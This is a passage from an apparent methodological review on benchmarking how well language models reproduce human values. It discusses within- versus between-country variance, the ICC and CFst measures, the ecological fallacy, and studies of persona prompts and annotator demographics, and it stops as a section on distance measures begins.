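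The people who agree to take part may also differ from the population. Only 2.3 per cent of Park and colleagues' participants had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6 per cent. A model could predict each participant well without representing Americans as a whole, so a benchmark that matches individuals still needs a representative sample or suitable weights.

Privacy is harder to deal with, because two hours of someone's life story is difficult to anonymise. Park and colleagues told participants this, gave them 25 years to withdraw their data, and have not released the interviews. Withholding the interviews protects the participants, but Peng and colleagues complain that it also prevents other researchers from checking how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

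An evaluator can limit the test to people who consent, but a model that passes could also be used on people who don't. Ahnert and colleagues raise the case of people who deliberately stay out of surveys but have their answers simulated anyway. Jiang and colleagues warn that a model of someone's values could help manipulate their politics. These dangers are reasons to be careful about building models that score well on individual matching, but they don't make it a worse measure of what a model knows about people.

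## How much people differ within countries and between them

The case for the national mean depends partly on whether most real countries resemble the divided country A or the like-minded country B. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, after whom the cultural map is named, have argued that differences between countries are much larger than differences within them. Most studies that measure individual answers have found more variation within countries than between them.

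### The intraclass correlation

The usual statistic for this question is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance in an answer that lies between groups, here countries:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2}$$

σ_B² is the variance of the countries' true averages, and σ_W² is the variance of people's answers around their own country's average. The ICC is 0 if every country has the same average. It is 1 if countries differ but everyone within a country gives the same answer. It also equals the correlation to expect between the answers of two people picked at random from the same country.

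Suppose a survey covers four people in each of three countries. They answer 1, 2, 2, 3 in the first country, 2, 3, 3, 4 in the second and 3, 4, 4, 5 in the third, so the averages are 2, 3 and 4. The variance within each country is 0.67, and the variance of the three averages is 1. Some of the variance between the averages is due to chance, because averages of four people would differ a little even if the countries were identical. Chance contributes σ_W²/n = 0.67/4 = 0.17, which leaves 0.83. The ICC is therefore 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.67) = 0.56.

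The ICC compares only averages, so it is 0 for countries A and B because their averages are the same. Yet 80 per cent of people in A would have to change their answer to reproduce B's distribution. Grouping the people of A by city and countryside gives an ICC of 0.95. So even when the ICC for countries is low, there can be large differences between other groups, or between the shapes of two countries' distributions.

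### Work values

Country explained very little of the variance in answers to the questions behind Hofstede's country scores. According to Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Hofstede acknowledged that the share was 4.2 per cent. Gerhart and Fang (2005), in *National culture and human resource management*, reanalysed his data and found between 1 and 7 per cent.

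Effects this small are easy to overlook in a large survey. Gerhart (2008), in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?*, complains that older studies, including Hofstede's, concentrated on statistical significance and sometimes treated the F statistic as a measure of size. F compares the variance of the country averages with the variance that luck alone would produce. With n people per country, it is roughly

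$$F \approx 1 + n\,\frac{\mathrm{ICC}}{1-\mathrm{ICC}}$$

At an ICC of 0.042, F is about 1.4 with ten people per country and about 45 with 1,000, although the countries differ by the same amount in both cases.

Hofstede's respondents also all worked for IBM. *Differences in work values* (van Hoorn, 2014) estimates the country share from individual answers to questions like Hofstede's, and aims to describe the general population. About 85 per cent of the variance lay within countries, so the ICC was about 0.15. It isn't certain why this is higher than Hofstede's figure, but IBM employees in different countries probably had similar jobs and schooling, which would make their averages more alike than those of whole populations.

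### Basic values

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, looked at more general values, such as security and tradition, using three datasets that measure them in different ways:

- the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries
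- the World Values Survey, with representative samples totalling 84,887 people in 62 countries.

Country explained on average 2 to 12 per cent of the differences between individuals, according to the summary in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018). People everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, competence and close relationships as highly important. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for a culture shared within a country but not outside it.

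People may judge themselves against their compatriots, which could make countries look more similar than they are. For example, a Swede who calls herself traditional may mean that she is traditional for a Swede. Fischer and Schwartz tested and ruled out both this explanation and national differences in how people use rating scales.

People in different countries can still differ in what they take a value to require. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The typical examples differed between countries, but participants in a second study of 677 people could match examples from another country to the right value. Hanel and colleagues also cite a finding that Turks value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less. An evaluator who asked only about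 equality in general would miss that difference.

### Sample averages are not people

The most widely quoted estimate may be from Taras and colleagues, who combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework. Country explained 16 to 21 per cent of the variance, depending on the value dimension, and they concluded that about 80 per cent of variation in values lies within countries. But each data point is the average of a sample, such as a group of Turkish managers or American students, so the figure is not an ICC for individuals.

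If the individual ICC is 0.10 and every study draws 100 people at random from its country, averaging cuts the variance within countries from 0.90 to 0.90/100 = 0.009. Country would then explain 0.10/0.109, or 92 per cent, of the variance between sample averages. Taras and colleagues found about 20 per cent. Samples from the same country evidently differed far more than random samples would, because the studies surveyed different kinds of people, in different decades and with different questionnaires. The "80 per cent within countries" mostly reflects these differences between samples.

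Taras and colleagues also argue that occupation is a better boundary for cultures than country. Seven occupational categories explained about half of the variance in power distance, the acceptance of unequal power. That is a large share for so few categories, but the variance is again between averages, so the result doesn't show that occupation explains half of the differences between individuals.

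Taras and colleagues' case for occupation over country is weaker for masculinity, Hofstede's term for putting achievement and competition above care and quality of life. Occupation explained 12.8 per cent of the variance and country explained 18.5 per cent. They still prefer occupation because its F statistic was 18.3, against 6.2 for country. Because 32 countries and regions have more chances to fit the data than seven occupations, F divides the explained variance by the number of categories minus one. A grouping with few categories can therefore have a higher F while explaining less of the variance.

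Gerhart's review describes a similar case, the GLOBE project, which surveyed 17,730 middle managers in 951 organisations and 62 countries. Country explained 23 per cent of the variance between organisations' average scores for their practices, so this figure also compares groups rather than individuals. GLOBE measured national culture by asking managers to describe their society instead of themselves. Gerhart expects such questions to produce more agreement within a country, since people may report what they consider typical, or even a stereotype. This matters when an evaluator asks a model what the average Brazilian thinks and has to choose human answers for comparison.

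### Religion and sexuality vary most

The country share also depends heavily on the topic. In *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) calculated ICCs for 243 variables from the latest wave of the World Values Survey. Their main analysis covers 87,882 people in 59 countries. They grouped the variables by the survey's own headings and then, as a check, by the judgements of 20 graduates from English-speaking countries. The table uses the graduates' grouping.

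| Topic | Share of variance between countries |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

A few unusual questions distort the averages for migration and corruption. Under the survey's own headings, economic values and the qualities people want in children both had ICCs below 10 per cent. No variable had an ICC above 50 per cent, so even on religion and sexuality, people differed more within countries than between them.

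The importance of family had one of the lowest ICCs. Because the ICC is a ratio, it can be low either because people within each country disagree widely or because nearly everyone in the world agrees. Palikot and colleagues consider family a near-universal value. If they are right, a country's average on this question describes most of its people well but hardly distinguishes that country from any other. An evaluator should therefore look at the variance within countries, in scale points, as well as the ICC.

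A question's ICC also depends on which countries are included. When Palikot and colleagues added data from the European Values Study, bringing the total to 88 countries and 147,260 people, the results correlated only 0.60 with the original ones. Adding many similar countries can change an ICC even if nobody's answers change.

Religion also stands out in another survey. In *Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”*, Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015) collected answers online from 8,883 people, almost all students, in 33 countries. The countries differed most on religion, family roles and living arrangements, everyday norms of behaviour, and ethnic nationalism. They differed less on the topics that cross-cultural psychologists study most, including values. National differences that appear even among students, a narrow group, probably exist in the wider population.

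### What an ICC of 0.10 implies

An ICC of 0.10 is near the middle of the individual-level estimates. Gerhart uses the statistician Jacob Cohen's common benchmarks, under which 1 per cent of variance is a small effect, 9 per cent is medium and 25 per cent is large, so an ICC of 0.10 is a medium effect. Its practical meaning depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare countries or describe people.

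Set the total variance to 1, so that σ_B² is 0.10 and σ_W² is 0.90. If country averages follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between two countries chosen at random is

$$\frac{2\sigma_B}{\sqrt{\pi}} = \frac{2 \times 0.316}{1.772} = 0.357$$

The standard deviation within a country is √0.90 = 0.949, so the gap is d = 0.357/0.949 = 0.376 standard deviations. If answers in both countries also follow normal distributions with the same spread, the two distributions overlap by

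$$2\,\Phi(-d/2) = 2\,\Phi(-0.188) = 0.85$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The typical pair of countries therefore overlaps by 85 per cent. A person from the country with the higher average gives a higher answer than a person from the other only about 60 per cent of the time.

The averages themselves can still be very precise. The reliability of a country average is the share of the variance between measured averages that reflects real differences instead of the luck of the sample:

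$$\text{reliability} = \frac{n \cdot \mathrm{ICC}}{1 + (n-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

With 1,000 people per country and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.10, meaning that 10% of the variance in answers is between countries, the country averages have a reliability of 100/100.9, or 0.99. If a second survey sampled another 1,000 people in each country, its averages would correlate at about 0.99 with those from the first. Even 81 people per country would give a reliability of 0.90.

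The table repeats these calculations for a lower ICC, close to Hofstede's 4.2 per cent, and a higher one, close to the figure for sexuality. The last column shows how much knowing a person's country reduces the typical error in predicting their answer, compared with predicting the average of all countries for everyone. This reduction equals 1 − √(1 − ICC).

| ICC | Overlap of a typical pair of countries | Reliability of averages of 1,000 people | Reduction in prediction error |
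|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 91% | 0.98 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 85% | 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.30 | 71% | 0.998 | 16% |

Hofstede could therefore have been right that his countries differed even if, as his critics said, country explained almost nothing about the individual employee. Reliability is above 0.97 in every row, so a low ICC doesn't refute a ranking of countries.

Small differences also add up over many questions. At an ICC of 0.10, someone guessing from one answer which of two typical countries a person came from would be right 57 per cent of the time. With ten unrelated questions, each with the same gap, the figure rises to Φ(0.188 × √10), or 72 per cent, and with 100 it reaches 97 per cent.

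In *Machine Learning Culture*, Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of two countries a World Values Survey respondent came from. Using ten questions on values, it was right for 73 per cent of people when choosing between the United States and Japan, 75 per cent for the United States and China, and 82 per cent for Japan and China. With up to 189 questions on all subjects, its average accuracy was 95.5 per cent for comparisons with the United States and 97.8 per cent for comparisons with China.

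The close match with the calculation is partly luck, since real questions are related to one another and some are far more useful than others. In 51 per cent of the American comparisons, the most useful question was whether the person had signed a petition, and in 32 per cent of the Chinese ones it was belief in God. A classifier will also use national differences in translation or answering style. Still, the results show that a person's answers can each be unremarkable for their country yet recognisably national as a set. A benchmark that scores each question separately gives a model no credit for reproducing that combination.

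### The effect of measurement error

All the country shares above that come from individual-level data are probably too low, because people answer inconsistently. Van Hoorn explains why in a note to *Differences in work values*. Random error adds equally to the variance within countries and to the total variance, but adds nothing to the variance between the countries' true averages, so the country share shrinks.

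Suppose the measured ICC is 0.10 and half of the variance within countries is error. Removing the error leaves 0.10 between countries and 0.45 within them, so the true country share is

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.45} = 0.18$$

The same correction nearly doubles Hofstede's figure, from 4.2 to about 8 per cent. The overlap between a typical pair of countries falls from 85 to 79 per cent when we compare people's stable opinions instead of their answers on one day.

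The figure of one half for the share of variance between people that is noise is an assumption. Among the Americans in Twin-2K-500, the share was 38.8 per cent. If it were the same in every country, a measured ICC of 0.10 would correspond to a true one of 0.15. The share surely varies by question, since someone's belief in God is probably steadier than their opinion on a tax they have never considered.

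The correction doesn't reverse the result. Even if half of the variance within countries were error, the between-country share for sexuality would rise only from 31 to 47 per cent. With that much error, most of the true variance would lie between countries only if their measured share were more than a third.

Some errors instead make countries look more different than they are, because they move a whole country's average. A mistranslated word affects everyone who receives that version of the questionnaire, and a national habit of choosing extreme options can have a similarly broad effect. Larger samples don't help, because another 1,000 people would answer the same mistranslated question. A reliability of 0.99 rules out sampling error but not an error that the whole national sample shares.

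### Comparing whole distributions with CFst

Since the ICC misses differences in shape, it can't show how far apart two populations are when their averages are similar. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, borrowed a measure from population genetics that compares the share of people giving each answer. Geneticists use the fixation index, F_ST, to measure how far two populations differ in the variants of a gene. The cultural version, CFst, treats each question as a gene and each answer as a variant:

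$$CF_{ST} = \frac{H_T - H_g}{H_T}$$

H_T is the probability that two people drawn from the combined population give different answers. H_g is the same probability for two people from the same country. CFst is 0 if the countries have identical distributions of answers, and 1 if everyone within each country gives the same answer but that answer differs between the two countries. Muthukrishna and colleagues average the results over many questions.

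The CFst calculation first reduces most rating scales to "agree", "neither" and "disagree", so that a national tendency to choose extreme options isn't counted as a difference of opinion. Country A then becomes 50/0/50 and country B becomes 10/80/10. Two people from A differ with probability 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.50, and two from B with probability 1 − (0.1² + 0.8² + 0.1²) = 0.34, so H_g, the average of the two, is 0.42. The combined population is 30/40/30, which gives an H_T of 0.66. CFst is therefore (0.66 − 0.42) / 0.66 = 0.36, although the ICC for the same two countries is 0. Because the options are merged, CFst can't distinguish a country where people agree mildly from one where they agree strongly.

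Muthukrishna and colleagues applied the measure to 170,247 World Values Survey respondents in 80 countries. The distance from the United States was 0.026 for Canada, 0.115 for Japan, 0.150 for China and 0.234 for Egypt, the furthest country. Even for Egypt, about three-quarters of the diversity in the two countries' combined answers was within each country. These distances are not directly comparable with an ICC for dozens of countries, because two countries lie closer to their own midpoint than to the average of all countries. An ICC of 0.10 would typically correspond to a distance of only about 0.05 between two randomly chosen countries with equal spreads.

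Two countries can be about equally far from a third and much farther from each other. Sweden and Colombia, for example, are 0.115 and 0.102 from the United States but 0.261 from each other. So if a model's answers are fairly close to American ones, that alone doesn't show which other countries' answers they resemble.

The average CFst distance between regions was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Indian regions were therefore about as far apart as the United States and Japan. A single distribution for India combines populations that differ as much as some pairs of countries. One for the United States loses very little regional variation, but it could still hide large differences between classes or parties, which a comparison of regions doesn't measure.

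### Which benchmark the figures favour

Country averages are highly reliable, which favours using the national mean for claims about how countries differ. The mean is most useful on religion and sexuality, where country matters most, and least useful on topics such as science, where one answer from a model could match many countries equally well.

Because answers overlap so much between countries, a claim that a model represents a population is better tested against the full distribution of answers than against the average. At an ICC of 0.10, a model that gave each country's exact average as the answer of every inhabitant would reproduce only 10 per cent of the variance between people. It would also make countries look like separate blocs, although most of their people's answers overlap. The distances between regions strengthen the case in India, where an evaluator should also check each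 region separately.

The figures don't yet show how much subgroup targets would add. Most variance lies within countries, but subgroup targets help only if that variance lies between recognisable groups, such as occupations or classes. Taras and colleagues make this plausible but don't establish it, because they have no individual-level data. As van Hoorn notes, Gerhart and Fang found more variation between organisations than between countries, but employer is too specific a category for most evaluators to use.

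Individual-level matching is a more reasonable target than the small reduction in prediction error might suggest. If the measured ICC is 0.10 and the American noise figure holds elsewhere, country accounts for 10 per cent of the total variance, momentary noise for 35 per cent and stable differences between people in the same country for 55 per cent. A model given only a person's country can account for only the 10 per cent due to country. The 55 per cent is also predictable in principle, and some of it may reflect differences between groups within a country.

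To divide it up, researchers would need to estimate five parts of the variance in each answer:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{country}} + \sigma^2_{\text{group}} + \sigma^2_{\text{country}\times\text{group}} + \sigma^2_{\text{person}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

The third term covers groups that differ in one country but not in another, such as city and rural people, who differ in A. If it is large, a single target for rural people in all countries would be misleading, and each country would need its own.

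Estimating all five requires representative samples from many countries, details of each person's social position, and a second round of the same questions a few weeks later. The World Values Survey provides the first two, but each person answers only once. Twin-2K-500 has repeated answers, but only from Americans. Repeating the questions with a few hundred World Values Survey respondents per country would probably be enough to estimate the noise and would cost far less than a new survey.

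## What group averages can and cannot say about people

Suppose that countries where people care more about religion also have higher average trust in the police. Within every one of those countries, religious people might still trust the police less than their less religious neighbours do. Inferring something about individuals from a relation between group averages is called the ecological fallacy, and the high reliability of country averages doesn't prevent it.

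### Illiteracy and immigration in 1930

The standard demonstration is *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, a 1950 paper by the sociologist W. S. Robinson. It uses American census figures for 97 million people aged ten and over. Among immigrants, 9.9 per cent were illiterate, compared with 3.1 per cent of people born in the country, yet the states with more immigrants had less illiteracy.

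| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being foreign-born | +0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black | +0.203 | +0.773 | +0.946 |

The usual explanation for the first row is that immigrants settled mainly outside the South, in places where the native-born had better schooling. In the second row, the sign is right but the size is badly wrong, and the error grows as the areas get larger.

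Robinson traced the discrepancy to the fact that the percentages don't show how many people were both Black and illiterate. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents, so the number who were both could have been anywhere from 0 to 76,000. The census counted about 4,000. The correlation among individuals depends on that number, but the correlation across divisions does not.

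Robinson listed well-known studies of voting, crime and birth rates that relied on area figures because nobody had data on individuals, and concluded that such figures can't stand in for individual data. In a passage quoted in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) on Andrew Gelman's blog, Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer say that Selvin later named this mistake the "ecological fallacy", in 1958, and that the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had already described it in 1939.

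### Splitting the covariance

Covariance measures whether two answers rise and fall together. Take person *i* in group *g*, and split the distance between that person's answer and the overall average into two steps:

$$x_i - \bar{x} = (x_i - \bar{x}_g) + (\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})$$

Do the same for a second question *y*, multiply the two expressions and average over everyone. Two of the four products vanish, because people's deviations from their own group's average add up to zero. What remains is

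$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \underbrace{\overline{(x_i-\bar{x}_g)(y_i-\bar{y}_g)}}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\overline{(\bar{x}_g-\bar{x})(\bar{y}_g-\bar{y})}}_{\text{between groups}}$$

where the long bars are averages over everyone. Group averages reveal only the second part, and nothing forces the two parts to have the same sign.

Here is an invented case in which they don't. Three people in each of three countries rate their satisfaction with their income and then their support for higher taxes, both from 1 to 10.

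| Country | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2, 6 | 4, 4 | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |
| F | 3, 7 | 5, 5 | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |
| G | 4, 8 | 6, 6 | 8, 4 | 6, 6 |

Across countries, average support for higher taxes rises with average satisfaction, with a correlation of +1. Within each country, more satisfied people want lower taxes, so the correlation is −1. The covariance is −2.67 within countries and +0.67 between them, for a total of −2.00. Each question has a total variance of 3.33, so the correlation across all nine people is −0.60.

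Dividing the covariances by the standard deviations gives an equation in correlations, which Robinson used in a rearranged form:

$$r = \eta_x\eta_y\, r_B + \sqrt{(1-\eta_x^2)(1-\eta_y^2)}\; r_W$$

The correlation among all individuals, r, depends on the correlation across group averages, r_B, the correlation within groups, r_W, and the share of each question's variance that lies between groups, η². If that share is 0.10 for both questions, a typical figure for countries, then r = 0.1 r_B + 0.9 r_W. A correlation of 0.8 across countries then adds only 0.08 to the correlation among individuals, which could be anywhere from −0.82 to +0.98, depending on the correlation within countries.

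The equation also explains why correlations across areas tend to be so large. Suppose two answers correlate at 0.20 among all individuals and 0.15 within countries. With the same shares, the correlation across countries has to be (0.20 − 0.135)/0.1, or 0.65.

### The reverse error

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake of building country scores from relations among individuals. Pooling the nine people above shows that satisfaction and opposition to taxes go together. The researcher might therefore treat the two as one trait, score each person as satisfaction minus tax support, and average the scores by country. People's scores run from −4 to +4. All three countries average 0, even though they differ on both questions.

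A scale designed for countries would add the two answers instead, because the country averages rise together. E then scores 8, F scores 10 and G scores 12. But everyone in E also scores 8, so this scale can't distinguish between people from the same country.

Na, Grossmann and colleagues (2010), in *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences*, found something similar in real data. They used several measures of whether people see themselves as independent or as embedded in relations with others. The measures distinguished between groups but barely correlated with one another across individuals. The same was true of measures of cognitive style.

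Hofstede avoided the reverse error by averaging each question within countries before looking for dimensions. When Tao and colleagues rebuilt the Inglehart-Welzel map, they calculated the weights from individuals' answers and then averaged by country. Their approach is defensible only if the ten questions correlate in much the same way across people as across countries.

### Hofstede's restriction

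Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz quote Hofstede as writing in 1980 that values are attributes of "individuals as well as of collectivities", although his interest was in the collectivities. In reply to critics, Hofstede (2002) insisted that his scores measured differences between national cultures. He conceded that nations aren't the best units for studying culture, but called them "better than nothing".

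*Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) argues that Hofstede ignores the restriction in his own books. One of its examples is his inference that industrial relations in the United States are aggressive because the country has a "masculine" score. If the criticism is fair, it counts against that inference, but the restriction itself looks sound.

Even comparisons between countries require matched samples, meaning people alike in everything measurable except nationality. Hofstede's *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013) gives a cautionary example. Two researchers had given a version of his questionnaire to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates. They were surprised that the results differed from his published score for the Arab region, which came from 141 IBM employees around 1970. Hofstede replied that he would have been surprised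 if the results had matched. He wrote that new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries but shouldn't be expected to reproduce the scores.

A language model that answers Hofstede's questionnaire isn't a matched sample of any country's office workers, so an evaluator can't look up its individualism score in his list to see which country it resembles. The evaluator could instead have the model answer as the same kind of person from several countries, and check whether the differences between those answers match the differences between the countries' published scores.

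### How similar the two structures are

The fallacy matters less if answers correlate across countries as they do across individuals. Hofstede found four dimensions among country averages and no matching ones among individuals. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues tested whether the two levels match in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* (2010), using Schwartz Value Survey data from 53 and 66 countries.

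They used multidimensional scaling to make two maps, one from individuals and one from country averages, in which values that go together lie close to each other. They then used Procrustes analysis, which aligns the two maps as closely as possible and measures how well they agree. The maps were substantially similar but not identical. Part of the mismatch came from the number of countries, since a map based on a few dozen averages is unlikely to be very stable, and part came from particular values whose positions differed between the maps.

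In a follow-up, *Value Isomorphism in the European Social Survey*, Fischer (2011) compared the individual and country levels using 21 items from the survey's 2002, 2004 and 2006 rounds. The shifts between levels were small but highly stable over time, which suggests they weren't due to chance. Values near the self-enhancement pole (power and achievement, for example) moved towards more social and less power-oriented positions when averaged by country. A high national average on such an item may therefore mean something slightly different from one person's high answer.

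For Schwartz's values, then, the structure found at one level is a decent first guess about the structure at the other. Na and colleagues' results give reason not to assume the same for other traits. Even if the two structures were identical, they would show only which values go together, and a country's average wouldn't necessarily be a good prediction of any inhabitant's answer.

### From a country persona to a country's people

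An evaluator commits the ecological fallacy by prompting a model to answer as a typical Jordanian, finding that its answers are close to Jordan's average, and concluding that it represents Jordanians. The test supports only a claim about the average, and adding more countries doesn't change that. A model that gave the correct average for every question in every country would get the between-country part of each covariance exactly right, but could still get the sign of the within-country part wrong.

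A conclusion drawn from a test of group averages is legitimate when it is about groups. Taras and colleagues accept that country scores may be suitable for studying how culture relates to other things measured by country, such as national income or corruption. A model with accurate country averages could be useful for such studies even if it simulated individuals poorly.

Taras and colleagues also think the argument over the fallacy may have done more harm than good, because researchers became preoccupied with whether Hofstede's indices apply to individuals and neglected the search for groups that share values more closely than countries do. Many researchers now add a paragraph about the limits of national averages but still use them. An evaluator who writes "average Jordanian" instead of "Jordanians" has avoided the fallacy, but hasn't shown that Jordanians were the right group to choose.

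### Demographic labels as predictors of judgement

People can make the same mistake about smaller groups. Many AI developers pay annotators to label text, for instance as toxic or harmless, and annotators from different social groups tend to label it differently. White annotators, for example, are on average more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white annotator is.

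A real difference between groups can be of little help in predicting an individual's answer. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 70 per cent of one and 60 per cent of the other call a comment toxic. The best guess for everyone is "toxic", so knowing a person's group never changes the guess. Group membership explains about 1 per cent of the variance in the answers.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographic information improves predictions of individual annotators' ratings. The data held 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans. The baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's ratings. A second version added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, using one attribute at a time. A third had the same extra layers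 but assigned people to groups at random, to separate the effect of demographic information from that of a larger model.

The table gives some of the macro F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Annotators | Baseline | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |
| Non-binary people | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |

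None of the differences was statistically significant, and for most groups the random version had the highest average. The scores for non-binary annotators are very uncertain because there were only 23 of them.

However, the baseline had already trained on roughly 17 ratings from each person. The experiment shows that a demographic label added nothing to those ratings, but it does not show whether a label would help with someone who has no ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues likewise say that group attributes can still serve as base rates. They also suggest that single attributes may be too coarse, since being a man may mean something different depending on education.

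Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed both gaps in a later study, *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The input was either the text alone or the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, with an identification number for the annotator, or with both.

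The four attributes improved predictions when the test used new texts but familiar annotators. The identification number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to it made no real difference. When the annotators were unfamiliar, the attributes gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

The attributes helped most with annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and gave no consistent gain for those with a common combination. The model apparently used a rare combination in place of the annotator's identification number, and learned little about how the attributes relate to judgements.

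Not all studies found the same thing. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss an experiment by Fleisig and colleagues in which adding demographic information to the text improved predictions, but adding identification numbers made them worse. In another experiment, by Gordon and colleagues, demographics helped, but adding individual identities helped substantially more. Differences in data or model design may explain the conflict. Still, the weak results for unfamiliar annotators fit those of Park and colleagues, whose simulations improved very little with demographic details.

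### Correlations across ten groups

Williams and colleagues compared persona prompts with fine-tuning, and tested the connections between opinions as well as the answers to single questions. Both methods used the small model Phi-3-mini. The fine-tuned versions came from OpinionGPT, whose developers had trained one for each group on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman.

Williams and colleagues covered ten groups: men, women, people over 30, older people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. They asked each of 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times for each group. Reversing the order of the answer options shifted the average answer by about a fifth of the scale, so they used the reversed order half the time.

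On single questions, the fine-tuned versions were closer to the survey than the persona-prompted model for eight of the ten groups. Their average distance from the human distributions was 0.198, against 0.219 for the persona-prompted model, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also gave only one answer less often, in 25 of the 1,930 combinations of group and question, compared with 98 for the persona-prompted model. But the fine-tuned versions often showed more disagreement than the real groups had.

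To measure how answers to different questions are related, Williams and colleagues dropped 18 questions whose answers have no natural order. They calculated each group's average answer to the remaining 175, then correlated every pair of questions across the ten groups. This gives 15,225 correlations for people and as many for each method. In the table below, pattern match is the correlation between the human and model sets of correlations, and error is the typical gap between matching values in the two sets. They then repeated the analysis with the questions merged into 12 topics.

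| | Pattern match, questions | Error, questions | Pattern match, topics | Error, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Human averages, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Personas reproduced the human pattern slightly better, while the fine-tuned versions had the smaller error on individual questions. Both methods did somewhat better than shuffled averages there. When the questions were merged into topics, the fine-tuned versions no longer matched the human pattern at all, although their error stayed below that of shuffled averages. Both methods fell far short of the agreement between two halves of the human sample.

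That agreement is nearly perfect partly because averages of large groups barely change when half the people are removed. The agreement doesn't mean that ten groups are enough to establish how opinions are connected. The groups also overlap, since a 50-year-old German woman belongs to at least three of them. Williams and colleagues' intervals account for randomness in the models' answers but not for the choice of groups, so a different ten might reverse the personas' small lead.

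The more basic limitation is that these are correlations across group averages. Williams and colleagues introduce the idea with *respondents* who value family and also respect authority, but their calculation shows whether *groups* that value family more also respect authority more. In terms of the equation above, they compared r_B but did not test r_W.

Suppose a model answers the income question and the tax question separately for countries E, F and G, matching each country's proportions exactly. Its averages are correct and correlate at +1 across the countries, so a comparison of averages would show no error. Yet within each country its answers to the two questions are unrelated, when they should correlate at −1. The models in the experiment also answered each question separately, so the 200th answer to one question had no connection to the 200th answer to another, and there were no simulated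 people whose opinions could go together.

### A test of structure within people

Williams and colleagues sketch the remedy in their discussion of limitations. The model would answer a whole questionnaire as one respondent, with its earlier answers in view, and then start again as another. The covariance split suggests how to score the result:

1. Subtract the group's average from each answer, separately for people and for simulated respondents.
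2. Correlate each pair of questions across respondents, using these differences. This gives r_W without any contribution from the group averages.
3. Compare the human and simulated correlations. Two halves of the human sample provide the ceiling. For the floor, shuffle the simulated answers to each question among respondents of the same group, which leaves every group's response distribution intact and destroys the connections.
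4. Report the correlations across group averages separately.

Inconsistent human answers complicate the third step. If 38.8 per cent of the variance in each answer is momentary noise, as in the American twin data, two stable opinions that correlate at 0.50 will correlate at only 0.31 in a survey. A model that gave each simulated person perfectly stable opinions would then look too coherent, even if it had the underlying structure right. The evaluator could correct for this by questioning both the people and the model a second time.

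Bang and colleagues compared how strongly opinions correlate among simulated and real respondents to American surveys, and found the correlations too strong among the simulated ones. The World Values Survey already has much of the human data needed to do the same across countries. If a model's correlations matched those of real Jordanians, that would show that it simulates plausible Jordanians, but not that it can predict a particular Jordanian's answers.

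## Which measure of distance to use

After choosing a reference distribution, an evaluator still needs a formula that expresses the distance between the model's answers and the reference answers as one number. The choice of formula can change which of two models looks closer to the population. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) point out in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* that this choice can be arbitrary unless researchers first state which properties they need.

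In the formulas below, a question has K options, pₖ is the share of people who chose option k, and qₖ is the share of the model's answers on that option. Fₖ and Gₖ are the cumulative shares of people and model answers, respectively, at option k or lower. Most examples use country B, whose people answer 0/10/80/10/0, and two invented models of it, X (20/10/60/10/0) and Y (0/25/50/25/0).

### Averages and profiles

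The simplest measure is the difference in means:

$$\Bigl|\sum_k k\,q_k - \sum_k k\,p_k\Bigr|$$

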